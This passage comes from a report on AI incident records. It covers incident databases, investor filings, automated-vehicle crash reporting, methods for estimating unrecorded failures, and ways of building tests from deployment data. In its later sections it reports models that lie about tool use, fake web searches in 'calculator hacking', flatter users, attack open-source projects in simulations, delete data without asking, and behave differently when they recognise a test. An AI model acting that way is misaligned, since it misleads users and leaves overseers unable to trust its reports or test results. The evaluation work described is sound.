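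Entries in the AI Incident Database also vary in size, and counting them gives an entry about a single person's death the same weight as one that covers many harmful conversations. The same search found 2 matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations they covered rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries, one of them about OpenAI's statement on its users.

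The AI Incident Database reflects the interests of a small group of contributors. By spring 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent 84% of them. Most contributors submit an incident when they happen to read about one, though some use search alerts or translation software to find more.

The database's front page in September 2026 listed five recent additions. Two concerned police officers who had used a network of licence-plate cameras to track partners or former partners. The officers misused a system that may have worked as designed. One of these entries relied on a news article from October 2022, so an incident can enter the database years after it happened. Another addition concerned an AI scribe that had falsely recorded that an Australian patient used illegal drugs, a case the country's public broadcaster had covered. A scribe that records a weekly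 dose as a daily one is less likely to make the news, even if it does more harm.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a failure must pass through before it appears in a public database:

1. The harm happens and someone can detect it.
2. Someone recognises it as a failure of AI.
3. Someone makes a record, and the record survives.
4. The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.
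6. The report fits the database's definition of an incident.

Small differences at each stage multiply into a large difference overall. If a dramatic failure has a 70% chance of passing each stage, its chance of passing all six is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. A quiet failure with a 40% chance at each stage has about a 0.4% chance of passing all six. The dramatic failure is less than twice as likely to pass any single stage but almost 29 times as likely to enter the database.

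Incident records over-represent sudden, visible harm to people who can speak for themselves. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that dependency and subtle persuasion are probably under-counted because they rarely produce a single event that someone could report. The incidents reached the study through journalists, lawyers, regulators or platforms, and none included a child's own account.

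News coverage can also distort trends. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes two opposite effects on the AI Incident Database. Growing public interest in AI produces more reports, while individual failures become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. According to the paper, the second effect is probably much stronger, which would mean that the database misses a growing share of incidents.

Mengesha and colleagues treat the recorded incidents as a minimum, reasoning that the true harm can't be less than what is on record. This is reasonable for most kinds of harm, but only after someone has removed duplicates and checked the allegations. The databases are more useful for discovering kinds of failure than for counting failures, because one well-documented case is enough to show a tester that a failure is possible.

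### What companies tell investors

Companies whose shares trade in the US must tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Their filings could provide information about AI incidents that doesn't depend on journalists. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) examines how many known incidents appear in these filings.

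Researchers began with 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, and matched 307 of them to 21 listed American companies. Most of the others involved private companies or organisations that they couldn't identify with confidence. For each match, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after the incident.

| Most specific disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
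|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related lawsuit or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| A general warning about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Incidents tended to appear in filings when they had cost money or led to legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that bought and sold homes with the help of an algorithm. General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary. None of the 57 incidents in which generative AI made an error led to a specific disclosure, though a tester of chatbots would most want to learn about these everyday errors.

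The general warnings were often only loosely related to what had happened. Just 84 of the 278 matched both the technology and the kind of harm. A warning as vague as "our AI may produce inaccurate results" would not help anyone write a test.

The study doesn't show that companies broke the law or hid anything. A wrong answer from a chatbot rarely matters to an investor in a company the size of Alphabet, and no general US rule required companies to report AI incidents during the period. The researchers also left out earnings calls, company blogs and regulators' announcements, where some of the incidents may have appeared. Every incident in the sample had attracted public attention, so the study can't show how companies treat failures that journalists don't cover.

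The result does not depend on one or two companies. Alphabet and Meta accounted for 167 of the 307 incidents, but when the researchers removed the five companies with the most incidents, 92.5% of the remaining incidents still had no specific disclosure. They also read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents without a specific disclosure and found nothing their search had missed.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) checked whether companies had warned investors about the types of risk involved in AI incidents. They combined three databases, which gave them 9,001 incidents, and could compare 1,901 of these with company filings from before and after the event. In half of those cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before or after. Companies had warned of the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but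 for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation.

Warnings have become more common. The share of incidents without a matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But the companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, which is close to Chincholikar and Chawla's figure. Filings can therefore show which risks worry a company, but they are a poor source of failures to test for.

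### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Automated driving has one of the fullest public records of any AI technology in use. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes. This requirement, the Standing General Order, covers automated driving systems, which drive by themselves, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a person supervises.

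NHTSA requires a report on a crash if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash involved at least one of several factors, including a death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, a towed vehicle, a collision with a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian, or certain property damage.

In 2025 NHTSA loosened its rules for reporting automated vehicle crashes. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) describes the earlier monthly reports, and FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) lists the changes.

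| Subject | Earlier rules | From 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the most serious crashes | One day | Five days |
| Crash involving several companies | Each company reports it | One company's report is enough |
| Month without a crash | The company confirms that it has nothing to report | No report |
| Minor property damage | Monthly report | Report only if the damage exceeds $1,000 |

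The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says NHTSA's new crash-reporting rules aim to simplify the process and focus it on critical safety information. Some of the changes should improve the data. NHTSA warns that totals in its charts can exceed the number of crashes, partly because several companies may report the same crash, and the new rules should reduce these duplicates. The longer deadline also gives companies time to check their facts.

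The data are also harder to interpret because companies no longer have to confirm a month without crashes. A missing report used to be a sign that something was wrong, but now it may mean either that there were no crashes or that a company failed to report them. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* criticises NHTSA because the amendment "does not meaningfully address underreporting by companies".

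The new rules also make it harder to compare 2024 with 2025. If the rate had stayed at 9.4 incidents per million miles, 187 million miles would have produced about 1,760 incidents in 2025, or 740 more than companies reported. The new rules are unlikely to explain a gap that large, because they applied for only about half the year. But if Waymo's share of the industry was 68%, the vehicles drove only about 137 million miles and the gap shrinks to roughly 270 incidents, much of which looser reporting might explain. The rate probably did fall, but the size of the fall is very uncertain.

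A crash count also misses dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. In July 2026 the Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, urged developers to stop driverless vehicles from interfering with police, fire trucks and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. If a vehicle blocks an ambulance without touching it, a patient could die and the incident might never appear in the crash data.

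California required companies testing automated vehicles on its public roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when the automated system stopped driving or a person took over. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles describes the reports as records of each company's own activity, not as comparisons, though journalists and investors may be tempted to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

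If one company has a disengagement every 20,000 miles on quiet suburban roads and another has one every 5,000 miles in a crowded city centre, the second company's system may still be the better driver. The second company may also tell its staff to take over at the first sign of trouble, which is safer for the public but raises its disengagement rate. If companies were ranked by that rate, the second company could improve its position by telling staff to wait longer.

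The California reports also left out some testing, including tests on private roads, in simulation and in other states. The state has since adopted regulations that require safety reports covering more than disengagements, so figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

Studies of crashes per mile come closer to measuring safety. Lin and colleagues discuss work by Kusano and colleagues, who compared crashes over 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars with benchmarks for human drivers. Knowing the mileage let the researchers account for how much the cars drove, but they also had to make the two sets of crashes comparable. A person who scratches a parked car may never tell the police, while a company may have to report the same scratch to a regulator, so counting every scratch would make the automated cars look worse. Comparing their trips on city streets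 with human driving on all roads could distort the result in either direction.

Fatal crashes are so rare that 7.14 million miles can't answer the most important question, whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the rule of three would only put the death rate below about 42 per 100 million miles, and the US rate is a little over one. Waymo announced in February 2026 that it had passed 200 million miles. If nobody had died over that distance, the bound would fall to 1.5, which is still too high to show that its cars cause fewer deaths. Less serious crashes are common enough to compare after far fewer miles.

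NHTSA plans to connect its crash data more closely with testing. OMB, the White House budget office, lists a proposed rule under which NHTSA would ask for comments on repeatable tests of automated driving and on measures that predict and track safety in use. If NHTSA collects test results and safety measures for the same vehicles, it could find out whether vehicles with better test scores have fewer crashes.

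### When compliance data can support a comparison

Lin and colleagues use driving as an example to argue that data a regulator collects to spot problems or check compliance with a rule may be accurate for that purpose without being valid for deciding which system is better. They identify five mismatches that can make such a comparison invalid, and propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of the conditions a comparison must meet. The last column of the table applies these conditions to a comparison of two AI scribes.

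| Mismatch | Condition in the contract | Comparing two AI scribes |
|---|---|---|
| Construct: the event counted doesn't represent the ability in question | Define the ability and show that the outcome represents it | Count wrong doses in the notes, not complaints from doctors |
| Exposure: the systems had different opportunities to fail | State the number of opportunities | Divide by the number of prescriptions dictated |
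| Domain: the systems worked in different conditions | Say which conditions the claim covers | Compare clinics with similar patients |
| Capture: the data came from different ways of finding and recording events | Document how people found, classified and shared the events | Have the same reviewers check both sets of notes |
| Governance: an interested party controls the evidence | State who had access, who chose the comparison and how independent they were | Let an outsider repeat the calculation |

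Under the contract, developers and regulators first state the claim, then identify the data needed to support it. Lin and colleagues want them to do this before release, because a company that never logged its exposure may be unable to reconstruct it. They also note that the organisation with the best data usually has an interest in the result. Waymo's involvement made a per-mile comparison possible, but it also made independent checks more important. Lin and colleagues recommend outside audits and controlled access to data, rather than excluding the companies.

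The proposal is sensible but untested. The researchers describe it as conceptual, and they don't say how closely two sets of conditions must match before a comparison is good enough. No two systems work in identical conditions, so a strict reader could use the contract to reject every comparison, including useful ones.

Mengesha and colleagues take a more permissive approach and compare one source with itself over time, because a bias that stays the same cancels out. If companies report 40% of failures in both years, the ratio between the two years' counts is still correct. Trends are therefore easier to establish than rankings, but the method fails when the share of failures reported changes, as it may have when NHTSA amended its order. Anyone using it should check for changes in rules, publicity and monitoring before interpreting a trend.

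Reports about AI medical devices can mislead even when the number of uses is known. Suppose one program for reading chest scans sometimes crashes and another sometimes misses a small tumour. The hospital notices a crash within minutes, but a missed tumour may go undiscovered for a year, and the doctors may then blame the disease or the person who checked the scan. Reports would therefore make the program that crashes look worse than the other. To correct for this, a hospital could have specialists re-read a random sample of scans, including those nobody had questioned.

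### Estimating the incidents that nobody recorded

When two lists cover the same kind of incident, the overlap between them gives a clue to how many incidents both have missed. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. If the first list has *n*₁ incidents, the second has *n*₂ and *m* appear on both, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose a list compiled from news reports has 60 incidents, one compiled from users' complaints has 40, and 12 appear on both. The news list contains 12 of the 40 incidents on the complaint list, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, there are 60 / 0.3 = 200 incidents in total. The two lists together cover 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 incidents, so about 112 are missing from both.

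The calculation assumes that an incident's chance of reaching one list doesn't depend on whether it reached the other. Newsworthy incidents break this assumption because they are more likely to reach both. The lists then overlap more than they would by chance, which makes them look more complete than they are. In the following invented example, the true total is 440.

| | Newsworthy incidents | Quiet incidents | All incidents |
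|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 40 | 400 | 440 |
| On the first list | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| On the second list | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| On both lists | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Estimate | 40 | 400 | 200 |

Each list catches half of the newsworthy incidents but only 10% or 5% of the quiet ones. The estimate for all incidents together is less than half the true number. In general, if *p*₁ and *p*₂ are an incident's chances of reaching the two lists, the estimate comes out at roughly

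*N* × (average *p*₁ × average *p*₂) / average of (*p*₁ × *p*₂)

When incidents with a high *p*₁ also tend to have a high *p*₂, the average of *p*₁*p*₂ is larger than the average of *p*₁ times the average of *p*₂, so the estimate is too low.

Estimating newsworthy and quiet incidents separately gives the right total in this example, but only if someone sorts the incidents correctly. The estimate for quiet incidents also depends on only two shared cases. It would have been 800 with one shared case and about 267 with three.

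Other errors raise or lower the estimate. If the person comparing the lists misses 4 of the 12 shared incidents because the descriptions differ, the estimate rises from 200 to 300. If 10 of the 60 entries on the first list are duplicates, the estimate should be 167, not 200. The method also can't count failures that had no chance of reaching either list, such as an error that nobody noticed.

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases both missed. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor would be a poor pair for this, since they probably draw on many of the same news sources. A hospital's internal records and its patients' complaints would be a better pair, though a serious injury would still tend to appear in both. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies the method to incomplete logs of AI agents and sets six conditions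 for its use. It uses only synthetic data, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on a company's real logs.

Researchers outside AI also work with incomplete records. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) combines several reporting systems to estimate deaths that none of them recorded. For groups of incidents, it estimates the number of incidents and the number of deaths separately. AI researchers could likewise estimate the number of incidents and the number of affected users separately, since one unrecorded incident may have affected one user or thousands.

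Another option is to report a range instead of a single estimate. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends bounds that widen as the share of unreported incidents grows. For example, a clinic might know the outcome of 900 out of 1,000 uses of an AI scribe, including 9 errors. If the other 100 were all correct, the error rate would be 0.9%. If they were all wrong, it would be 10.9%. This range is wide, but it doesn't depend on assumptions about the missing cases, and it shows how much uncertainty the clinic could remove by checking them.

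For common failures, a random sample is better than any of these corrections. If a developer graded 20,000 conversations chosen at random and found 60 failures, the estimated failure rate would be 0.3%, with a 95% range from about 0.2% to 0.4%. The result would not depend on who complained or which stories reached the news, though it would still depend on the grader. Rare failures need much larger samples, so finding them through reports still takes less work.

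### Gaps in coverage

Incident records are weakest where journalists and researchers rarely look. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that the databases over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No applicant can afford to challenge the model, and the lender eventually replaces it without anyone having named the problem.

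These gaps are hard to measure because many datasets don't record language or country. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects failures of AI agents, doesn't record the language of its sources or where an incident happened. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* didn't record the country of its incidents either. Recording both would take little work and would show which languages have few reports compared with their share of use.

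The registry's counts also reflect who publishes. A single independent research site supplied the largest share of its records, and companies with well-developed disclosure programmes are more visible than others. Deployers therefore can't assume that an agent with fewer entries is safer. People also seldom report cases in which a safeguard worked, so the registry can't show how often safeguards fail.

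The data also cover business use poorly. The main studies of conversations with Claude and ChatGPT focused on consumers, and a business that finds an error in its own system may fix it without telling anyone. The companies in Singapore's pilot volunteered, so they are not a representative sample. Public bodies could partly fill this gap by asking a random sample of businesses how often their staff correct an AI system's work. Respondents could not report errors that nobody noticed, but the survey could include businesses that have had no public incidents.

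Openly released models may be the hardest to cover, because their developers often can't see how people use them. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A victim might be unable to tell which model the worm used. A database could then record the attack as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, and the model's developer would never learn that a new test was needed.

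## Turning deployment evidence into tests

Incomplete incident records can still supply good tests. After fixing a bug, software developers often add a check that fails if the bug returns. An AI system needs many such checks for each fault, with varied wording and repeated runs.

### From one failure to a test

An online shop cuts its refund period from 60 days to 30 for anything bought from 1 June. On 12 June, a customer who bought a coat on 3 June asks the shop's AI assistant how long she has to return it. The assistant says 60 days. She brings the coat back after 45 days, and the shop refuses to take it. (The figures in this example are invented.)

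The shop first reconstructs the failure. Its log holds the conversation, the model version, the system prompt and the two pages that the assistant's search tool found, one with the old rule and one with the new. Engineers run the conversation 50 times with the same pages, and the assistant gives the wrong answer 20 times. A single run would have had a 60% chance of missing the problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that a model doesn't always repeat real failures in a replay, partly because engineers can't reconstruct the original environment perfectly.

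To find the cause, the engineers change one thing at a time.

| Change | Wrong answers in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Tell the model today's date | 19 |
| List the new page first | 6 |
| Remove the old page | 0 |

The shop had forgotten to delete the old page, and the model tended to rely on whichever page came first. Deleting the page solves the shop's problem. But the same tendency could mislead customers of any business that keeps an outdated rule in its files, so the model's developer needs a test for it.

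The testers now have to state the general fault. A useful statement is that the assistant presents an old rule as current after a new document has replaced the one it came from. "The assistant says 60 days instead of 30" is too narrow, because a model could just learn the right number. If the statement were only "The assistant gives wrong information", testers wouldn't know which tests to write.

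The testers use this statement to write 200 variants. They change the subject (warranties, delivery fees, train fares), the language, the order of the documents and the place where the date appears. They also write 50 cases in which the older rule applies, such as one about a coat bought on 20 May. Without these, a model that always quoted the newest page would get a perfect score.

The testers use a language model as the grader because a script that looks for "30 days" would reject a correct answer such as "you have until 3 July". They have the shop's staff check 100 of the model's decisions. They also decide in advance whether to pass an assistant that expresses uncertainty and refers the customer to a person.

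The developer receives 140 of the variants, and the testers keep the other 60 hidden. They hide whole groups, such as every case about train fares, because a hidden case that differs from a visible one only in the shop's name would be little harder than the visible one. OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that half the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests came from an automated attacker that had produced none of the training data.

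After the developer has tried to repair the model, the testers run the old and new versions on the same cases.

| Cases | Old version: failures | New version: failures |
|---|---|---|
| 140 visible variants | 53 (38%) | 6 (4%) |
| 60 hidden variants | 23 (38%) | 15 (25%) |
| 50 cases where the older rule applies | 1 (2%) | 10 (20%) |

The new version has mostly learned the visible cases. It also now often wrongly quotes the new rule to customers who bought under the old one. The developer tries again, and failures on the hidden variants fall to 5%. The testers should then write new hidden cases, because the developer used the results on the old ones to guide its work.

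Finally, the testers compare a prediction with later use. They expect documents to conflict in 2% of refund conversations, and the model failed in 5% of such cases in the test, so they predict a wrong answer in 2% × 5% = 0.1% of refund conversations. After the release, the shop grades 20,000 randomly chosen refund conversations and finds 60 wrong answers, or 0.3%. Documents conflicted in 1,200 of the conversations, or 6%, and the model failed in 5% of those, the same rate as in the test. The testers underestimated how often documents would conflict, so they should correct that estimate and keep the test.

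OpenAI reports that it built tests from failures in internal use, and that improving a model on those tests led to safer behaviour in later use. This result directly supports the procedure, but OpenAI reported it without failure rates.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) provides a fuller example. The company sampled a million conversations and identified about 38,000 in which people wanted advice on their own lives. A Claude model graded these for sycophancy and found it in 9% of them. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answer and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic wrote artificial conversations with the same kinds of pushback and used them to train its next models. It then tested the new models on real conversations in which older ones had been sycophantic. On relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6. Much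 else had changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training data caused the improvement. The results also don't include the sycophancy rate in ordinary use after the release.

### Weighting results by use

Testers can correct for an unrepresentative mix of tasks by weighting each result. If *w*ₖ is the share of use that belongs to task *k*, and *r*ₖ is the failure rate on that task, the overall failure rate is

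*R* = Σ *w*ₖ *r*ₖ

Suppose the shop's assistant fails on 1% of questions about tracking an order, 4% of those about delivery problems and 10% of those about refunds.

| Mix of tracking, delivery and refunds | Calculation | *R* |
|---|---|---|
| Test set: 70%, 20%, 10% | 0.7 + 0.8 + 1.0 | 2.5% |
| Ordinary use: 30%, 30%, 40% | 0.3 + 1.2 + 4.0 | 5.5% |
| After the holidays: 20%, 20%, 60% | 0.2 + 0.8 + 6.0 | 7.0% |

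The assistant is the same in all three rows, but customers encounter failures in ordinary use at more than twice the rate measured in the test. The test mix also understates the value of a repair. If the developer cuts the failure rate on refunds from 10% to 2%, the overall failure rate falls by only 0.8 percentage points in the test, from 2.5% to 1.7%, but by 3.2 points in ordinary use, from 5.5% to 2.3%.

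Testers who know the usage mix can reweight old results, but the answer may be imprecise. With *n*ₖ test cases for each task, the standard error of *R* is

√( Σ *w*ₖ² *r*ₖ(1 − *r*ₖ) / *n*ₖ )

A set of 1,000 cases in the 70/20/10 mix contains only 100 refund questions. Reweighting the results to match ordinary use gives an estimate of 5.5%, with a 95% range from about 3.0% to 8.0%. If the testers had divided the 1,000 cases 30/30/40, the range would have been 4.1% to 6.9%.

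How often a topic comes up also affects which fault a developer should fix first. In Anthropic's study, sycophancy was most frequent in conversations about spirituality, at 38%. The company worked on relationships instead, where the rate was 25%, because people asked about them far more often. Relationships made up 12% of the advice conversations, so sycophantic conversations about relationships were about 12% × 25% = 3% of the total, or a third of all the sycophantic ones.

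### Replaying real conversations

A developer can get a realistic mix without calculating weights by testing a new model on a random sample of recent conversations. Three OpenAI researchers described such "production evaluations" in a blog post in December 2025. All three then worked on the larger study by Williams and colleagues, which uses slightly refined versions of the post's categories of misaligned behaviour. The method has five steps:

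1. Pick random user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep everything up to and including each message, and delete what followed.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grader for each kind and count how often it occurs. The result is a forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

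The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Software removed identifying details. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for information. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a search of replayed conversations would have found it before release. This is encouraging, but the fault was fairly common and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the search.

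Anthropic tested newer models by having them continue real conversations about suicide and self-harm. It chose difficult conversations rather than random ones, including some that older models had handled badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1. The two had scored 98.6% and 97.2% on single invented messages that showed a clear risk, so the replays revealed a difference that the simpler test almost missed. But the replays measure whether a model can recover from a bad start, not how often it would respond badly in ordinary use.

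### How accurate the forecasts were

The table gives some of the forecasts that Williams and colleagues made for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
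| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, and anyone who assumed the new model would behave like the old one would have missed a threefold increase. The last three forecasts predicted decreases, but the rates rose.

Across all 20 categories, replay did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. Its predictions were closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Replay is therefore most useful for detecting large changes. However, a developer can't be sure that a large predicted change is real. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) acknowledges that it might be an artefact of the method.

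The researchers registered their forecasts in advance, which makes the results more credible. They registered one set publicly before GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, then improved their method and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later found that they had copied one of the previous model's rates as 74 instead of 267.7. Replay had appeared slightly better than assuming no change, though the difference was not statistically significant. After they corrected this and another error, it appeared slightly worse.

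OpenAI has used replay for later models too, although its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that estimates from replay are sometimes significantly biased. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had a model flag serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 serious flags (0.063%) and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73 (0.135%). Both rates are forecasts, and the comparison does not test either against later use. OpenAI's staff may also work differently from its customers.

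The way people use a model also changes while it is on the market. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than it did between successive models, although changes to system prompts may explain some of this. They suggest replaying the most recent conversations available.

Tests built from deployment data still miss very rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Finding an unknown fault takes more cases than measuring a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times, so their search of 700,000 conversations would cover only behaviours that occur at least once in about 35,000 conversations.

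### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in use, and realistic inputs make tests harder to recognize. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read conversations and classify each as a test or real use. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests. The figure was between 98.9% and 100% for every group of traditional tests. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, explained most of these classifications.

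Public bodies can also build realistic tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) summarised the tasks in logs of UK AI Security Institute staff working with Claude Code. They then had a language model act out the user and the tools so that other models could attempt the same tasks. Models were shown pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked to pick the simulated one. Most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

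The same models could still tell that scenarios offering a chance to sabotage safety research were tests. Souly and colleagues distinguish between clues in the environment, such as a fake-looking tool, and clues in the task itself. Better simulation can remove clues in the environment, but a model may still reasonably infer that it is being tested if people rarely give it that kind of task.

Replaying real tasks doesn't always prevent a model from noticing that it is being tested. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra scored well only because it noticed the test. But a model may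 notice a test without writing that down, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out about another developer's model.

Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention that it was being tested, though so far with only modest effects on its behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures how well models can distinguish 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use, and lets users replace the transcripts as tests and real-world use change.

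### Where converted tests go wrong

Tests copied from real failures can reward developers for fixing only those failures. OpenAI partly addresses this with a test built from ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. The test records whether the new model repeats that error and whether it makes any error. A model that had only memorised the corrections would do well on the first measure and poorly on the second.

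The UK institute's tests of Astra show how much a small change in instructions can affect a test result. The institute built a simulation from incidents in which models under test had attacked real open-source projects. Astra made similar attacks in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Operators should include the clearer instruction, but a developer that tested only with it would learn little about what happens when an operator forgets it.

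Published cases can also end up in training data, and a model may learn the answers from them. Keeping some cases hidden helps, and so does writing new ones after the model is trained, as OpenAI did for several of its Astra tests.

Conversations that use live tools are harder to replay. If the shop replayed June's conversations in August, its order database would have changed, and an assistant with access to the real refund system might pay out money. OpenAI instead uses another language model to simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tested this on coding tasks by having a judge model pick which of two endings was real. With a basic simulator, the judge picked the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected by chance, when the simulator had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only versions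 of network services. For Astra, with a different judge, the figure was 42.6%.

Most replays also stop after one reply, so they don't show how a user would react to it. Williams and colleagues tried longer simulations in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts.

Graders make mistakes too, and these matter most when failures are rare. If a share *p* of answers are failures, and the grader catches a share *s* of them but wrongly flags a share *f* of good answers, the share it flags is

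*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose 0.1% of the shop's answers are wrong, and the grader catches 95% of these but also flags 0.5% of correct answers. It will flag about 0.59% of all answers, nearly six times the true failure rate, and about 84% of its flags will be false. The testers can estimate the true rate as *p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*), where *q* is the share of all answers flagged, *s* is the share of wrong answers flagged, and *f* is the share of correct answers flagged. To estimate *s* and *f*, people need to check a sample of answers that the grader passed as well as those it flagged.

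Graders sometimes mark acceptable answers as failures. Souly and colleagues reviewed a sample of the answers their grader had flagged as sabotage and found that every flag was false. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hateful content, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow. OpenAI also suspected that removing personal details from conversations had caused false reports of fabricated facts.

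### What a public body can do without the conversations

A public testing body can do much of this work without seeing any user's messages.

| Step | What it can do itself | What it needs from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the failure | Rebuild it with invented names and documents | Model version, instructions and tool responses |
| Find the cause | Change one input at a time | Checks of the company's own software |
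| State the general fault | All of it | Nothing further |
| Write variants | All of it, with experts in the subject | Nothing further |
| Choose a grader | Measure its errors on invented cases | Its error rates on real cases |
| Keep cases hidden | Choose and store them | A promise not to keep or train on them |
| Run old and new versions | Run the test and publish the results | Access to both versions |
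| Compare with later use | Record the forecast and check the arithmetic | Counts of failures and exposure |

A public body is well suited to keeping test cases hidden from developers, because it has no model of its own to improve. But when a tester runs hidden cases on a model hosted on the developer's servers, the developer receives them too. The tester must therefore either agree with the developer on what it may store or run the model on its own computers.

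Public data can partly replace private conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but not accurate enough to decide a release. Because WildChat came from ChatGPT users, it may also work less well for other companies' models.

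A public body can also use its own staff's records, as the UK institute did. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) uses a method that needs even less data. It took only the first message from each of 50 real coding sessions, had a model recreate the rest, and compared the results with the originals for realism. A government department could do the same with its own assistant, though civil servants' questions differ from those of the general public.

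When a test needs records that only a company holds, a public body can have the test run where the records are kept. Anthropic has let outside partners do something similar with a tool that analyses Claude conversations. The partners set the research questions and tried them out on WildChat before the tool processed any Claude users' data.

Checking a forecast requires the most trust in the developer. A public body can ask a developer to submit its predictions before release, along with the graders it will use and the dates on which it will do the count. The public body can then see whether the developer changed any of these later, as anyone can with the public record of the GPT-5.4 forecasts. But the observed rates still come from the developer, so the public body would need to audit the count or grade a random sample under one of the private access arrangements.

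## Turning shared tests into technical standards

Testers can compare results only if they run a test the same way. A public body can encourage this by publishing guidance, which it can write and change by itself. A technical standard takes longer because the members of a standards organisation have to agree on it. Both are usually voluntary, but a law can reward companies that follow a standard.

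Singapore's test methods have gone through most of the stages between a pilot and a standard.

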